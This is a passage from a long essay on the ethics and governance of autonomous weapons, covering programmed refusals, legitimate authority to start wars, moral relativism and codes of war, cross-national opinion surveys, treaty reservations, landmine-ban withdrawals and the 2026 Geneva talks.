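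A state could program the weapon to refuse unlawful orders. The weapon could warn the operator that an attack looks illegal, or block it, as Arkin's ethical governor was meant to do. A machine doesn't fear a court martial or want to please its comrades, so it might refuse more reliably than a soldier would when an order is clearly unlawful.

Programming a weapon to refuse certain orders only moves authority to whoever wrote the refusals. A ministry that wrote them could remove them before ordering a massacre, and a company that wrote them would have a say in how the country fights, which was the government's complaint against Anthropic. The problem is less serious when different people write the orders and the refusals. A legislature could require certain refusals by law and forbid commanders to switch them off. That would protect against a rogue officer in a decently run state, but it would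 do little against a government that controls its legislature.

Soldiers also provide a kind of protection that shared software does not, because there are many of them. Suppose an officer orders 100 soldiers to fire on a crowd, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops the killing. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

If 100 drones run the same software, and it has a 5% chance of recognising an order as unlawful, the chance that at least one drone recognises it is still 5%. Real soldiers don't decide independently, and at My Lai most of them obeyed or stood by. But a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of fleeing villagers, and then reported the killings. Good software might recognise an order to shoot villagers as unlawful far more than 5% of the time. But if it fails, it may fail in every drone at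 once, with nobody like Thompson there to see it.

### MacIntosh's case for automating the law

MacIntosh thinks that the rule of law requires automation. Laws exist so that everyone lives under the same principles, applied impartially, but human officials are biased, tired and weak-willed. Machines could be free of these faults. Programmers would also make mistakes, but they could work calmly instead of deciding under fire, with overseers and interest groups checking for bias.

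He adds that a robot wouldn't have to master all of morality. Legislators make laws, judges interpret them and police make arrests, and nobody expects one person to do all three jobs well. A robot would need to do only its own job at least as well as a fallible human. In his view, officials who score applications against a checklist are already slow parts of a machine that policymakers designed.

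His example from war is a country that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its allies would use any weapons it sent for revenge. It could send autonomous weapons "programmed by us" instead, and so perhaps break the cycle of killing. This is attractive if the alternative is arming people who may want revenge. But the people of the other country would live under rules that foreigners wrote, and they could not appeal to a judge or vote those foreigners out.

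That is a problem for the whole argument, because the rule of law requires lawmakers to obey the law too. A machine that carries out a dictator's decrees without bias doesn't bring the rule of law any closer. MacIntosh's division of labour also depends on people lower down being able to object, as when police report that a law isn't working or judges find it unconstitutional. When a defence ministry writes a weapon's rules, interprets them and turns them into code, much of that resistance disappears.

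MacIntosh argues that part of understanding law is knowing that people should sometimes break it, so a machine that obeyed blindly would not fully understand law. He thinks a machine could in principle be sophisticated enough to decide when to break the law. But then an army would face Bellaby's problem of a weapon that may disobey.

### Phillips and the authority to start a war

*The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) considers a system that could start a war, rather than just fight in one that people started. A government sets it up in peacetime to watch armed groups abroad. The system detects a real and imminent attack that diplomacy can't stop, and sends machines to capture or kill the people responsible, too quickly for any official to intervene. The machines keep civilian casualties as low as they can. Phillips asks, "Who went to war here?"

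Just war theory normally requires a legitimate authority, usually a state, to make that decision. Defenders of the system can reply that the state made it in advance by switching the system on, much as a state is already legally responsible for what its officials do. Phillips answers that the people in whose name a war is fought, and perhaps those it is meant to help, must be able to veto it. If most Kuwaitis had objected to the 1991 American campaign to free Kuwait, that would have been a good sign that something was wrong with it. If a war is over before these people hear about it, they have no chance to veto it.

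This is also a reply to MacIntosh. If machines began a war purely to uphold the law, it would be fought in the name of justice, but no political community would have decided to fight it. Phillips recognises that some people would rather drop the requirement of proper authority than give up the machines. He finds it hard to imagine a competent machine starting the Iraq War, and leaves open whether the principles should change.

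The argument is persuasive about the system he describes, but it applies to few existing weapons. Russia, for example, was already at war when it sent the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia. The argument could matter more for standing defences. If drones guarding a disputed border fire on a lost patrol, they may start a war that neither government wanted. Whoever decides when they may fire is partly deciding when the country goes to war, so it would be odd to leave that decision to an engineer or a junior official. Giving a minister a minute to call off the drones would restore a veto of sorts, but it would hardly belong to the public.

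### Democracies and authoritarian states

The law of war imposes the same duties on democracies and dictatorships, and both have legal authority over their own armies. Whether they have the same moral authority depends on the theory. By Raz's test, a dictatorship with excellent maps could have authority over its officers on the location of hospitals. Estlund would deny that the dictatorship could oblige them to fight an unjust war, because a state that jails its critics has no honest way of finding out that it is wrong. He thinks some of Hitler's soldiers were to blame for not asking whether anyone was checking that the war was just, and that the blame is clearer for generals than for privates, who knew less and had fewer choices.

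Refusal is also less of a safeguard in a dictatorship. A rule that a human must approve every attack protects people only if that human can refuse, and an officer who expects prison or worse for refusing may approve everything.

The difference between the two kinds of state matters most when a rule permits killing. Nobody needs a mandate to order that a drone stay away from hospitals, and an engineer in a dictatorship should install that rule as readily as one in a democracy. Authority matters when the rule requires her to allow an attack she suspects is wrong. In a democracy with open debate and independent courts, she has some reason to think that the state has considered the question more carefully than she could, but in a dictatorship she usually has no such reason. Even a democracy, however, consults only its own citizens, and the people its drones may kill are usually citizens of other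 countries.

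## Moral relativism and rules of war

A government might argue that foreigners are not entitled to a say in the moral rules its weapons follow, because right and wrong in war differ between societies. China leaned toward this view in its 2021 position paper, which asked countries to observe national or regional ethical norms when developing autonomous weapons. The strength of the argument depends on what kind of relativism it relies on, because the word covers several claims, and one can be true while another is false.

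### Three claims and an argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes three claims. The first is that moral codes differ, which anthropologists and historians can test. The second is moral relativism itself, which holds that "shooting prisoners is wrong" may be true relative to one society's code and false relative to another's, but is never simply true. The third is that each society should tolerate the others, living by its own code and leaving them to live by theirs. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a historian could document a hundred codes of war and still think that all but one were mistaken.

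Duties can vary from place to place without moral relativism being true. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1978) sets such cases aside with the example of a driver who ought to keep left in England and right in France. Both duties come from one principle, to drive on the side that law and custom require. Similarly, if soldiers surrender with a white cloth in one country and by kneeling in another, a drone could store a list of signals for each country and still follow a single rule on surrender.

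The argument from relativism to state authorship needs all three claims and one more:

1. Societies have deeply different moral codes for war.
2. A moral code is correct only for the society that holds it.
3. Each society should follow its own code and leave others to follow theirs.
4. A state speaks for its society.
5. Therefore each state should write the rules for its own weapons, and outsiders should not interfere.

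Writers on civilian AI have used parts of this argument. *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent* (2023) questions whether programmers can rely on fixed duties alone, because humanity may never agree on what those duties are. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) proposes that AI learn each culture's values by using inverse reinforcement learning to infer its members' goals from their behaviour. This would be a dangerous way to train a weapon, because software trained on soldiers' behaviour would learn how they actually treated prisoners, which their own code might condemn.

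### How far codes of war differ

The major traditions have surprisingly similar views on killing non-combatants. Reichberg, Turner and Popovski (2009), in *Norms of war in cross-religious perspective*, conclude from a volume of studies that nearly all religious traditions protect non-combatants. The Laws of Manu, an ancient Hindu code, forbid a warrior to strike an onlooker. The *Sima Fa*, a Chinese military text from about the fourth century BC, orders troops to send the old and the young home unharmed, and not to treat other adults as enemies unless they fight. According to Muslim tradition, the first caliph, Abu Bakr, told his army to spare women, children and the elderly.

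In 16th-century Christian Europe, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria drew up a similar list that included farm workers and travellers. Afsaruddin, in *Justice, Nonaggression, and Military Ethics in Islam*, notes that Islamic law had protected such people long before. Japan fits the pattern least well, because its warrior codes focused on loyalty and courage and contained much less about villagers.

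Traditions differ more on how to treat people who surrender. Hindu soldiers may not kill prisoners, the wounded or deserters, according to an essay from Santa Clara University, and Manu also protects a man who joins his palms or says "I am yours". Even the *Arthashastra*, a Hindu manual known for ruthless statecraft, requires troops storming a fort to spare those who give themselves up. The Quran refers to freeing or ransoming prisoners, but many classical jurists also let the ruler execute captured men. Vitoria thought strict justice might allow an army to kill guilty enemies who had surrendered, but that the custom of nations protected them.

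In China, Sunzi's *Art of War* advises generals to treat captives well, largely because they can be useful. Yet the general Bai Qi is notorious for killing an army that had surrendered at Changping in 260 BC. The historian Sima Qian put the dead at about 400,000, though modern scholars doubt the figure.

Within a lifetime, Japan changed how it treated prisoners of war. Foreign observers praised its treatment of Russian prisoners in the war of 1904–5. In 1941 the army's Field Service Code told soldiers not to live to suffer the shame of capture, and many of them despised enemies who had been captured. Anyone who wants to program "the Japanese code" into a weapon would therefore have to choose which period's code to use.

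These texts record what jurists, priests and generals thought proper, and armies often ignored them. They also aren't evidence of what people now think about machines. In *The need for and nature of a normative, cultural psychology of weaponized AI*, Clancy, Bode and Zhu (2023) complain that philosophers, lawyers and political scientists have done most of the work on the subject, and call for standard tests of moral intuitions across cultures.

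Some of the remaining disagreements are really about facts. Suppose two armies both forbid attacks on people who take no part in a war. One believes that villagers who carry shells for a militia do so willingly, and the other believes that the militia threatens to shoot them if they refuse. Interviews with the villagers might settle which army is right. The armies might then agree, or they might still disagree about how to treat people who act under threat. Religious beliefs can also lead to such disagreements, for instance if a commander thinks that God will reward the innocent dead, but interviews could not settle whether that is true.

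People would still disagree on other questions even if they agreed on all the facts. Reichberg and colleagues report that advocates of terrorism often hold civilians responsible for what their governments do, and so count them as legitimate targets. They also describe the Israeli army's "purity of arms" code, which is meant to keep all civilian deaths low but gives a state's own civilians priority over the enemy's. Someone would have to decide whether software that estimates civilian harm should count both groups equally. Some Hindu authors would permit using nuclear weapons as a last resort, while Shia teaching rejects even possessing them.

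David Wong, a philosopher who defends a moderate relativism, offers a harder example in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. In *Descriptive relativism*, Wong (1998) has relativists reply that different circumstances cannot explain why people disagree about sacrificing one innocent person to save a hundred. That is fair, but this is the dispute between deontologists and consequentialists, and it divides colleagues in the same philosophy department. The disagreement is deep, but it is not between societies. The first premise of the argument is therefore true of some rules, such as how much risk to accept for foreigners, but largely false of the rule a weapon would need most, which is not to attack people who are not fighting.

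### Harman, Wong and the universalists

Harman argues from an account of moral demands, since disagreement alone doesn't show that nobody is wrong. On this account, a demand applies to a person only if he accepts it, or would accept it but for ignorance of the facts, failure to think it through, or irrationality. Harman adds that informed and rational people can reject even basic demands. His example is a professional criminal who has no qualms about killing for gain and has made no mistake in his reasoning. On Harman's view, the demand not to kill doesn't apply to this man, so others may lock him up, but they misuse moral language if they say he ought not to have killed.

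Applied to war, Harman's account would excuse a general who sincerely rejected the rule against killing prisoners. Many philosophers reject the account for that reason. They think a moral demand can give someone a reason to act even if no reasoning would move him to act on it. Harman answers that such a demand would be like a law that a person has no reason to obey. MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, “Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence”* sets out a different doubt, raised by the philosopher David Lyons. We may hold back from telling a criminal what he ought to do because it would be pointless or seems unfair to judge him by standards he doesn't share. Neither explanation requires the standards to be relative.

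Even if Harman is right, few generals would qualify for the exemption. Harman grants that one person often accepts several moralities. A general who teaches the Geneva Conventions at his staff college, and protests when the enemy shoots his men after they surrender, has probably accepted the rule he wants to be exempt from.

Wong's relativism is less permissive. He holds that there is more than one true morality, but that human nature limits what a true one can contain. He thinks morality exists to make cooperation possible and to help people flourish, so any adequate code must include some return of good for good. A society may rank shared values as it likes within those limits, for example by putting community above individual liberty. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his book *Natural Moralities* describes it as perhaps the most persuasive defence of relativism yet written,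 but contains the objection that a universalist could accept much of this variety by saying that general principles apply differently in different places.

Wong's limits give less protection in war than one would hope, because a code can sustain cooperation among its own members while permitting almost anything against outsiders, as many have done. To protect enemy prisoners, Wong would need to extend reciprocity to relations between enemies. This would be a fairly natural step, since armies that spare prisoners often do so in the hope that the enemy will spare theirs, but it gives a strong army little reason to spare prisoners from a weak one.

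Universalism, as Tilley (2000) defines it in *Cultural Relativism*, holds only that some moral judgements are valid for everyone, so one rule of war that bound every army would be enough to make it true. Universalists usually argue that moral disagreements come from mistakes, prejudice or self-interest, which is plausible in some cases. For example, the belief that capture was shameful suited Japanese commanders who wanted their men to fight to the death. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) repeats the common criticism that relativism provides no standard for choosing between conflicting moral systems. A related criticism is that a relativist can say the rules have changed since ancient armies routinely enslaved their captives, but has trouble saying the rules have improved.

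Kant's reply to relativism is the most ambitious. If practical reason yields the categorical imperative, then it binds every rational agent, whatever society they grew up in. Kant's test asks whether a person could will that everyone follow the same rule. It rules out feigned surrender everywhere, without relying on local values, but it does not protect soldiers who surrender sincerely. A general could will that every army shoot its captives if he accepted being shot himself, and Japan's 1941 military code asked its soldiers to accept something close to that. To condemn the general, a Kantian needs the formula of humanity, which a society that despises prisoners may refuse to apply to them.

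According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relativists consider arguments over Kant just as hard to settle as the moral disputes he was supposed to resolve. They have a point, and the second premise remains open. But a government that relies on that premise is basing its right to kill people on a contested philosophical theory, and it still has to show that the theory supports tolerance.

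### Williams on tolerance

Moral relativism cannot support a universal rule against interfering with another society's values. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Interlude*, a short chapter from 1972, called the popular form of relativism "possibly the most absurd view" ever advanced in moral philosophy. This form holds that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", then concludes that it is wrong for one society to interfere with another's values. The premise rules out the conclusion, because this "wrong" is supposed to bind everybody. A relativist can say only that non-interference is right for his own society, and only if that society's code includes it. If a neighbouring country's code requires it to destroy other people's autonomous weapons, the relativist has no ground for saying that the neighbour is wrong.

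A relativist might drop the universal duty and keep a local one. Wong once proposed a principle, derived from Kant, that people should not interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to those others if the others were rational and informed. Combined with relativism, the principle would protect more practices from interference than it would alone. For example, if a society restricts the press for the good of the community, outsiders who value free speech might be unable to justify intervening, because their arguments all appeal to values that the society ranks lower.

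In war, however, Wong's principle counts against letting a state write its weapons' rules alone. A drone strike is about as severe as interference in another society can be. A government that accepted the principle would have to justify the rules to the people under the drone, in terms they had reason to accept.

Williams argued that the nature of morality can't settle in advance whether one society should interfere with another. He asked whether a burglar who finds the householder trying to murder someone must stand aside because he is trespassing. Williams did not conclude that societies should interfere whenever they disapprove, and he acknowledged that many had done so ignorantly, and often with more brutality than they were trying to stop.

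In later work Williams defended a narrower relativism "of distance". He thought it inappropriate to call a medieval samurai's outlook just or unjust, because nobody today could adopt it, but appropriate to judge outlooks that people today could adopt. This might excuse modern readers from judging Bai Qi, but it would not cover two opposing armies that buy similar drones and train at similar academies.

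### Whose code protects a soldier who surrenders

Most examples in the literature on relativism are practices within one society, such as polygamy or arranged marriage. In war, the attacker and the person killed usually belong to different societies, so the principle that each society should follow its own code doesn't determine whose code applies.

Feigned surrender is a useful test case because traditions have differed about it. Before the battle of Red Cliffs in AD 208, the Chinese general Huang Gai offered to defect to his enemy Cao Cao, then sent burning ships into his fleet. Chinese readers have admired the trick for centuries, but Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to surrender. Muslim tradition is wary of wrongly assuming that an enemy is pretending. Usama ibn Zayd, a companion of Muhammad, killed an enemy who professed Islam at the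 last moment, and said the man had spoken only out of fear. Muhammad rebuked him, asking whether he had opened the man's heart to find out.

Suppose two countries, North and South, are at war. Three Northern soldiers pretend to surrender, then shoot two members of the Southern patrol that comes to collect them. The next morning, five other men from the same battalion, who knew nothing of the trick, walk out of a wood with their hands up. South's code holds a whole battalion responsible for its members' actions, so Southern drones ignore any surrender from a battalion that has faked one in the past 48 hours. A Southern drone kills all five men. North's code judges each soldier separately, and a Northern drone in the same position would have held fire unless somebody reached for a weapon.

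North and South could disagree partly about facts. If South believes that most surrenders after such a trick are false and North believes that few are, records from earlier battles might help. But suppose both accept that one in five of these surrenders is false. South's rule then kills, on average, four soldiers who meant to surrender for every one who was pretending. The governments can agree on that figure and still disagree about whether the four had lost their protection.

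South might say it has to protect its patrols. That is a serious reason when a frightened sergeant applies the rule, but a poor one when a drone does, because the drone can watch the men from above while the patrol stays under cover. If South keeps the rule anyway, its real reason is probably punishment.

Lyons distinguished two kinds of relativism, which lead to different conclusions here. On the first, an act is right when it fits the code of the agent's group. The drone's killing of the five men was then permissible, because it fit South's code, and their families have no complaint that anyone in South needs to hear. On the second, a judgement is valid when it fits the code of the group making it, so "the killing was wrong" is valid in North and "the killing was permissible" is valid in South. These judgements seem to contradict each other. A relativist can remove the contradiction by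 reading each one as a report about the speaker's own code, but this implies that the two governments don't disagree, and they plainly do disagree about whether the five men should be alive.

A drone's decision to spare someone should not depend on how much his own society values him. Applying the victims' code may seem fairer, and it would have saved the five, but it would also have let American troops in 1945 shoot Japanese soldiers who surrendered, because the Japanese army condemned surrender.

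South's code can show that its officers have honored their commitments to one another, but not that a Northern soldier has given up his right not to be killed. Harman thinks a group's morality comes from an implicit agreement among its members, and that its demands apply only to those who are party to it. If so, moral rules between North and South, including any under which a soldier gives up that right, would have to come from an agreement that included both. A relativist of this kind has a reason to want the two states to write the rules together, which is nearly the opposite of what the argument for state authorship was meant to show.

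### A state is not a culture

The argument also assumes that a state represents its society's moral views. To use a contrast from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the world's cultures are closer to a moving Jackson Pollock, with strands that cross and mix, than to a Mondrian, with firm-edged blocks of colour. Hindu thought, for example, contains both the dharmayuddha doctrine of righteous war and the kutayuddha doctrine, which permits force to keep power and territory. If the Indian defence ministry followed one of them, it would be taking a side in an old argument among Hindus, even before considering the views of India's Muslims, Christians and Sikhs.

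People also belong to several groups at once. The codes of a Catholic engineer's church, country and profession may conflict over whether she should help an American drone company build a weapon, and relativism doesn't settle which she should follow. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the same difficulty against Wong, using the example of Confucian families in a mostly individualistic United States. If the majority's norms determine what is morally true, the families are mistaken because they are outnumbered. If their own tradition determines it, the state has no special standing. Allowing each person a separate morality would avoid the conflict, but then no state could speak for its citizens on moral questions.

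Williams pointed out that a major issue may be whether a group should count as "a society" or whether its future is bound up with that of a larger group, and gave the example of black people in the United States. A state's borders may follow a colonial map, and its rules of engagement may come from officers who took power in a coup. Citizens may still have good reasons, independent of relativism, to let their government write a weapon's rules, such as a fair vote or better information.

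### Thin morality and shared rules

Michael Walzer proposed a middle position in *Thick and Thin* (1994). He recalled watching marchers in Prague on television in 1989, carrying signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He understood at once that they wanted an end to official lies and arbitrary arrests, though he might have disagreed with many of them about how to pay for health care. Walzer calls the detailed morality of a particular society thick, and the part that outsiders can recognise thin. Thin morality consists mostly of prohibitions on things like murder, torture and tyranny. He thinks each society starts with a thick morality, rather than agreeing on the thin part first and building on it, and that the overlap becomes visible in a crisis.

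Thin morality fits the history of codes of war better than relativism does. Writers in India, China, Arabia and Spain, with little in common, all told soldiers to leave bystanders alone. Thin morality would also justify limits that no state may remove from its weapons, such as a ban on hunting civilians. But a weapon needs thick, detailed rules. "Do not murder" doesn't specify how certain an identification must be, or whether the five men from the wood were still protected. South would insist that it had murdered nobody. Thin morality can rule out the worst code a state might write, but it still allows many bad ones.

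States could also agree on detailed rules without agreeing on why they are right. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that the people drafting a list of universal rights in the 1940s could agree on the rights as long as nobody asked for their reasons. The law of war works the same way. Reichberg and colleagues admire its neutral language, which people of any religion or none can understand, but worry that rules separated from religious traditions may not motivate the soldiers who must obey them.

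A drone doesn't need a motive to follow a rule, so the worry about motivation applies only to the people who program and launch it. The reasons behind a rule matter more when a case arises that its writers didn't foresee. Suppose three states agree that their drones will never attack soldiers who surrender. One believes that God commands mercy, another wants its own soldiers spared, and the third follows Sunzi and finds prisoners useful. The enemy then begins to execute captives. The first state keeps the rule, the second is tempted to suspend it, and the third may suspend it once it has more prisoners than it can feed.

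States that can't agree on the reasons for a rule have to spell out more of what it requires in the treaty itself. The Third Geneva Convention does this for prisoners of war by forbidding reprisals against them, whatever the enemy has done. A treaty on autonomous weapons would need a similar clause for soldiers who are surrendering to a drone but have not yet been captured.

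## How far nations disagree about the rules

In November 2026 governments met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, and they could not agree to use the word "negotiate". Something other than moral codes probably explains most of the deadlock, though a relativist might take it as evidence that nations have incompatible moral codes for war. People in different countries give fairly similar answers when researchers ask about these weapons, and nearly every government has accepted the same basic law of war.

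### Public opinion in different countries

In 2018 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about using autonomous weapons in war. According to its report, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 61% opposed it and 22% supported it. Support was highest in India, where 50% were in favour and 37% against, while Israelis were evenly split, with 41% on each side. In China 60% opposed the weapons, slightly more than in Britain (54%) or the United States (52%).

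Ipsos ran a similar poll in 28 countries in 2020–21, and opposition was again 61%. The Defense Post's *Opposition to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Remains Strong* reports that it reached 76% in Sweden and 73% in Turkey, and that India was the only country where opponents did not outnumber supporters. Opponents could give more than one reason for their view. In Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons*, 66% of them, or roughly 40% of everyone polled, agreed that the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. The survey also found that 42% of opponents said the weapons might malfunction.

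India's result may not represent the whole country. Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) covers a later survey of 20,025 adults for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. According to the poll's notes, the samples from India, China, Israel, Brazil and several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Ipsos used the same online platform in 2020–21, so India's earlier sample may have been skewed in the same way.

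For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in early 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Five were tasks such as analysing satellite images or suggesting targets. The sixth, a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units with no human intervention, got the lowest rating in every country. Respondents also rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

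| Country | Rating of the autonomous system | Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The ninth country was China, where the average rating for all six uses together was 5.39, the highest in the survey.

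The two columns are hard to reconcile. People agreed strongly with a rule against machines deciding to kill, yet the average rating of a machine that does so fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain. Some respondents probably endorsed the rule and also approved of the system. They may have pictured it shooting at missiles or empty tanks, or thought that a person who switches a machine on still controls it. The researchers point out that they described a defensive system, and they expect people would object more on principle to an offensive one.

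Differences between countries were small and made up about 5% of the variation in support for the six uses. The rest was between people in the same country. Two Germans are likely to disagree about military AI much more than the average German and the average Spaniard do. Nearly half of the 5% disappeared once the researchers accounted for other attitudes, such as optimism about AI and willingness to use military force. However, the survey left out Russia, India, Israel and Ukraine, and people in different countries may use its seven-point scale differently.

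### Whether opposition depends on error rates

Unlike an opinion poll, an experiment can test whether people who oppose autonomous weapons would accept a more accurate one. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different facts and compare their answers.

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 999 Americans read about a UN-approved operation against insurgents, in which a commander could send either a remotely controlled drone or an autonomous one. Versions of the scenario differed in how likely each drone was to hit the wrong target and in whether military leaders accepted responsibility for civilian deaths. People tended to prefer the remotely controlled drone, but many switched when they read that the autonomous one was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Whether military leaders accepted responsibility made no clear difference, although responsibility is central to Sparrow's case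 against autonomous weapons. A follow-up survey found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition.

The same research group, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, then tested whether this was peculiar to Americans. *Mind over Metal* (2026) describes their preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from their institute, PRC Prague, reports that people in all four countries reacted similarly to information about targeting risks, although Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

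The evidence on rivals is weaker. In the four-country experiment, it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, people in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain who distrusted Russia were slightly more favourable to military AI. Someone with no trust in Russia would rate the six uses only about 0.3 points higher, on average, than someone with complete trust. People who thought AI was dangerous also supported military AI slightly more. They may fear that an enemy will have it and their own army won't, but a survey taken at one moment can't establish that.

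Some reactions to weapons look like fixed rules. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog, 2026) describes an American experiment on weapon taboos in general. Expected civilian casualties affected people's judgements most, but the type of weapon still mattered after accounting for casualties and effectiveness.

Average support can also shift sharply even if a minority never changes its view. Suppose 30% of people would reject an autonomous drone however accurate it was, and the other 70% prefer whichever drone makes fewer mistakes. Support for the autonomous drone would jump from 0 to 70% as soon as it became slightly more accurate than the alternative, even though 30% of people had followed a constraint throughout. The nine-country data are consistent with this pattern. People who objected to machine killing on principle rated the autonomous system lower, but optimism about AI had about four times as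 much effect.

Most people seem to state a fixed rule but apply a conditional one, so polls may stop helping campaigners against autonomous weapons if the weapons come to make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Campaigners cite polls because the Martens Clause, a passage in several treaties on the law of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience".

### Shared treaties with different exceptions

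All 193 members of the United Nations have joined the Geneva Conventions, and more than 170 states have also joined Additional Protocol I. The states that have not joined the protocol include the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Turkey and Indonesia.

The states that have not joined Additional Protocol I do not generally claim a right to attack civilians. Several of them have fought insurgents or hold disputed territory, and the Protocol makes it easier for guerrillas to qualify as lawful fighters. This change was a large part of President Reagan's objection in 1987, when he called the Protocol "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed". The United States still accepts the ban on attacking civilians as customary law.

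States that joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions have not always accepted its rules as absolute. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it reserved the right to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on civilians with measures the Protocol would otherwise forbid. It may take these measures only to make the enemy stop, and only after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. A British drone programmed never to attack civilians would therefore follow a stricter rule than Britain has accepted.

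Some states accept the rules but not outside scrutiny. In 2019 Russia withdrew its recognition of an international commission's authority to investigate serious violations of the Protocol. Its duties towards civilians stayed the same, but outsiders lost one way of checking whether it met them.

### Allies with different rules

Even close allies bring different rules to the same war. Governments that join a coalition often attach caveats, or national limits on what their troops may do. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, France objected to bombing bridges in Belgrade. In Iraq in 2003, Australian pilots called off some attacks because the targets did not satisfy Australian rules. In Afghanistan, Germany kept most of its troops in the north. Until 2009, the rules on their pocket cards required them to shout a warning before firing in many situations where an American soldier would not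 have had to.

Some caveats reflect different readings of the law. The United States counts as military objectives objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil the enemy exports to pay for weapons. Many of its allies think an object must contribute more directly to military action. An American target list for a shared drone might therefore include oil tankers that a German lawyer would remove. Other caveats have more to do with voters at home, who may not forgive a government for casualties in a distant war.

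A coalition can combine prohibitions fairly easily. If one country keeps its drones at least 200 metres from hospitals and another requires 500, a shared drone can stay 500 metres away and satisfy both. But it can't satisfy both if one country's rules require an attack, for example to defend a convoy, and the other's forbid it. The convoy's escort would need to know before setting out which country's rules the drone would follow.

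### Withdrawals from the landmine ban

Members of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines promise "never under any circumstances" to use them, which is one of the most absolute rules in the law of weapons. An anti-personnel mine is a very simple autonomous weapon, so the treaty is a reasonable guide to how a ban on more advanced ones might fare.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made mines necessary for their defence. Russia had never joined. Ukraine couldn't leave in the same way, because a member at war when its notice period ends has to stay in until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, a step the treaty doesn't provide for.

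Finland and Poland probably withdrew from the landmine ban because they saw a greater danger, not because their people had changed their minds in a single year about whether landmines are wrong. A threshold deontologist could defend the withdrawals by arguing that the risk of invasion had become grave enough to override the constraint. A consequentialist would say that the ban had only ever been worth keeping while the mines weren't needed. The five governments that withdrew gave up a rule about one weapon, but said they would continue to obey the law of war, which includes the rule against attacking civilians.

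The threat from Russia does not fully explain the withdrawals from the landmine ban, since Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay in. Still, five governments that had described the ban as unconditional left within three months of one another. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be open to the same pressure, probably more so, because an army needs time and equipment to relearn how to lay mines, but may only need to change a setting if its drones can already fly autonomously.

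### What governments want

Most governments support new rules on autonomous weapons, at least in principle. In 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on them by 166 votes to three, with Russia among those opposed. The resolution warned of "the risk of an emerging arms race" (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Fewer countries support a binding treaty, though support is still broad. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which counts 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

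Countries including Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted governments to negotiate a treaty within a year. Ireland also led a group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, that proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* reporting. Britain did not join them. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on any whose effects humans can't adequately understand, predict or control.

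The United States prefers voluntary standards for autonomous weapons and would largely leave each state to impose its own controls in line with the law of war. According to the legal news service Jurist, Russia argues that existing law already covers these weapons and that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Both positions concern how to regulate the weapons, and neither depends on a different view of who may be killed.

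China's position is further from a ban than it sounds, at least if a weapon must have all five features in China's 2022 definition to count as unacceptable. Even the Zaporizhzhia drone, which nobody could have stopped after launch, would probably fall outside that definition, because a person chose the gas station and no public evidence suggests the drone learned anything in flight. Türk's second category might well cover the drone. Two governments could therefore both say they oppose unacceptable autonomous weapons and still disagree about almost every weapon in use.

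### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that adds rules on particular weapons through separate agreements called protocols. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Jurist reported that by the conference's midpoint, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

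*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, so he is not a neutral observer, and he had to rely partly on what delegates said about closed meetings. But news reports match his account of the outcome.

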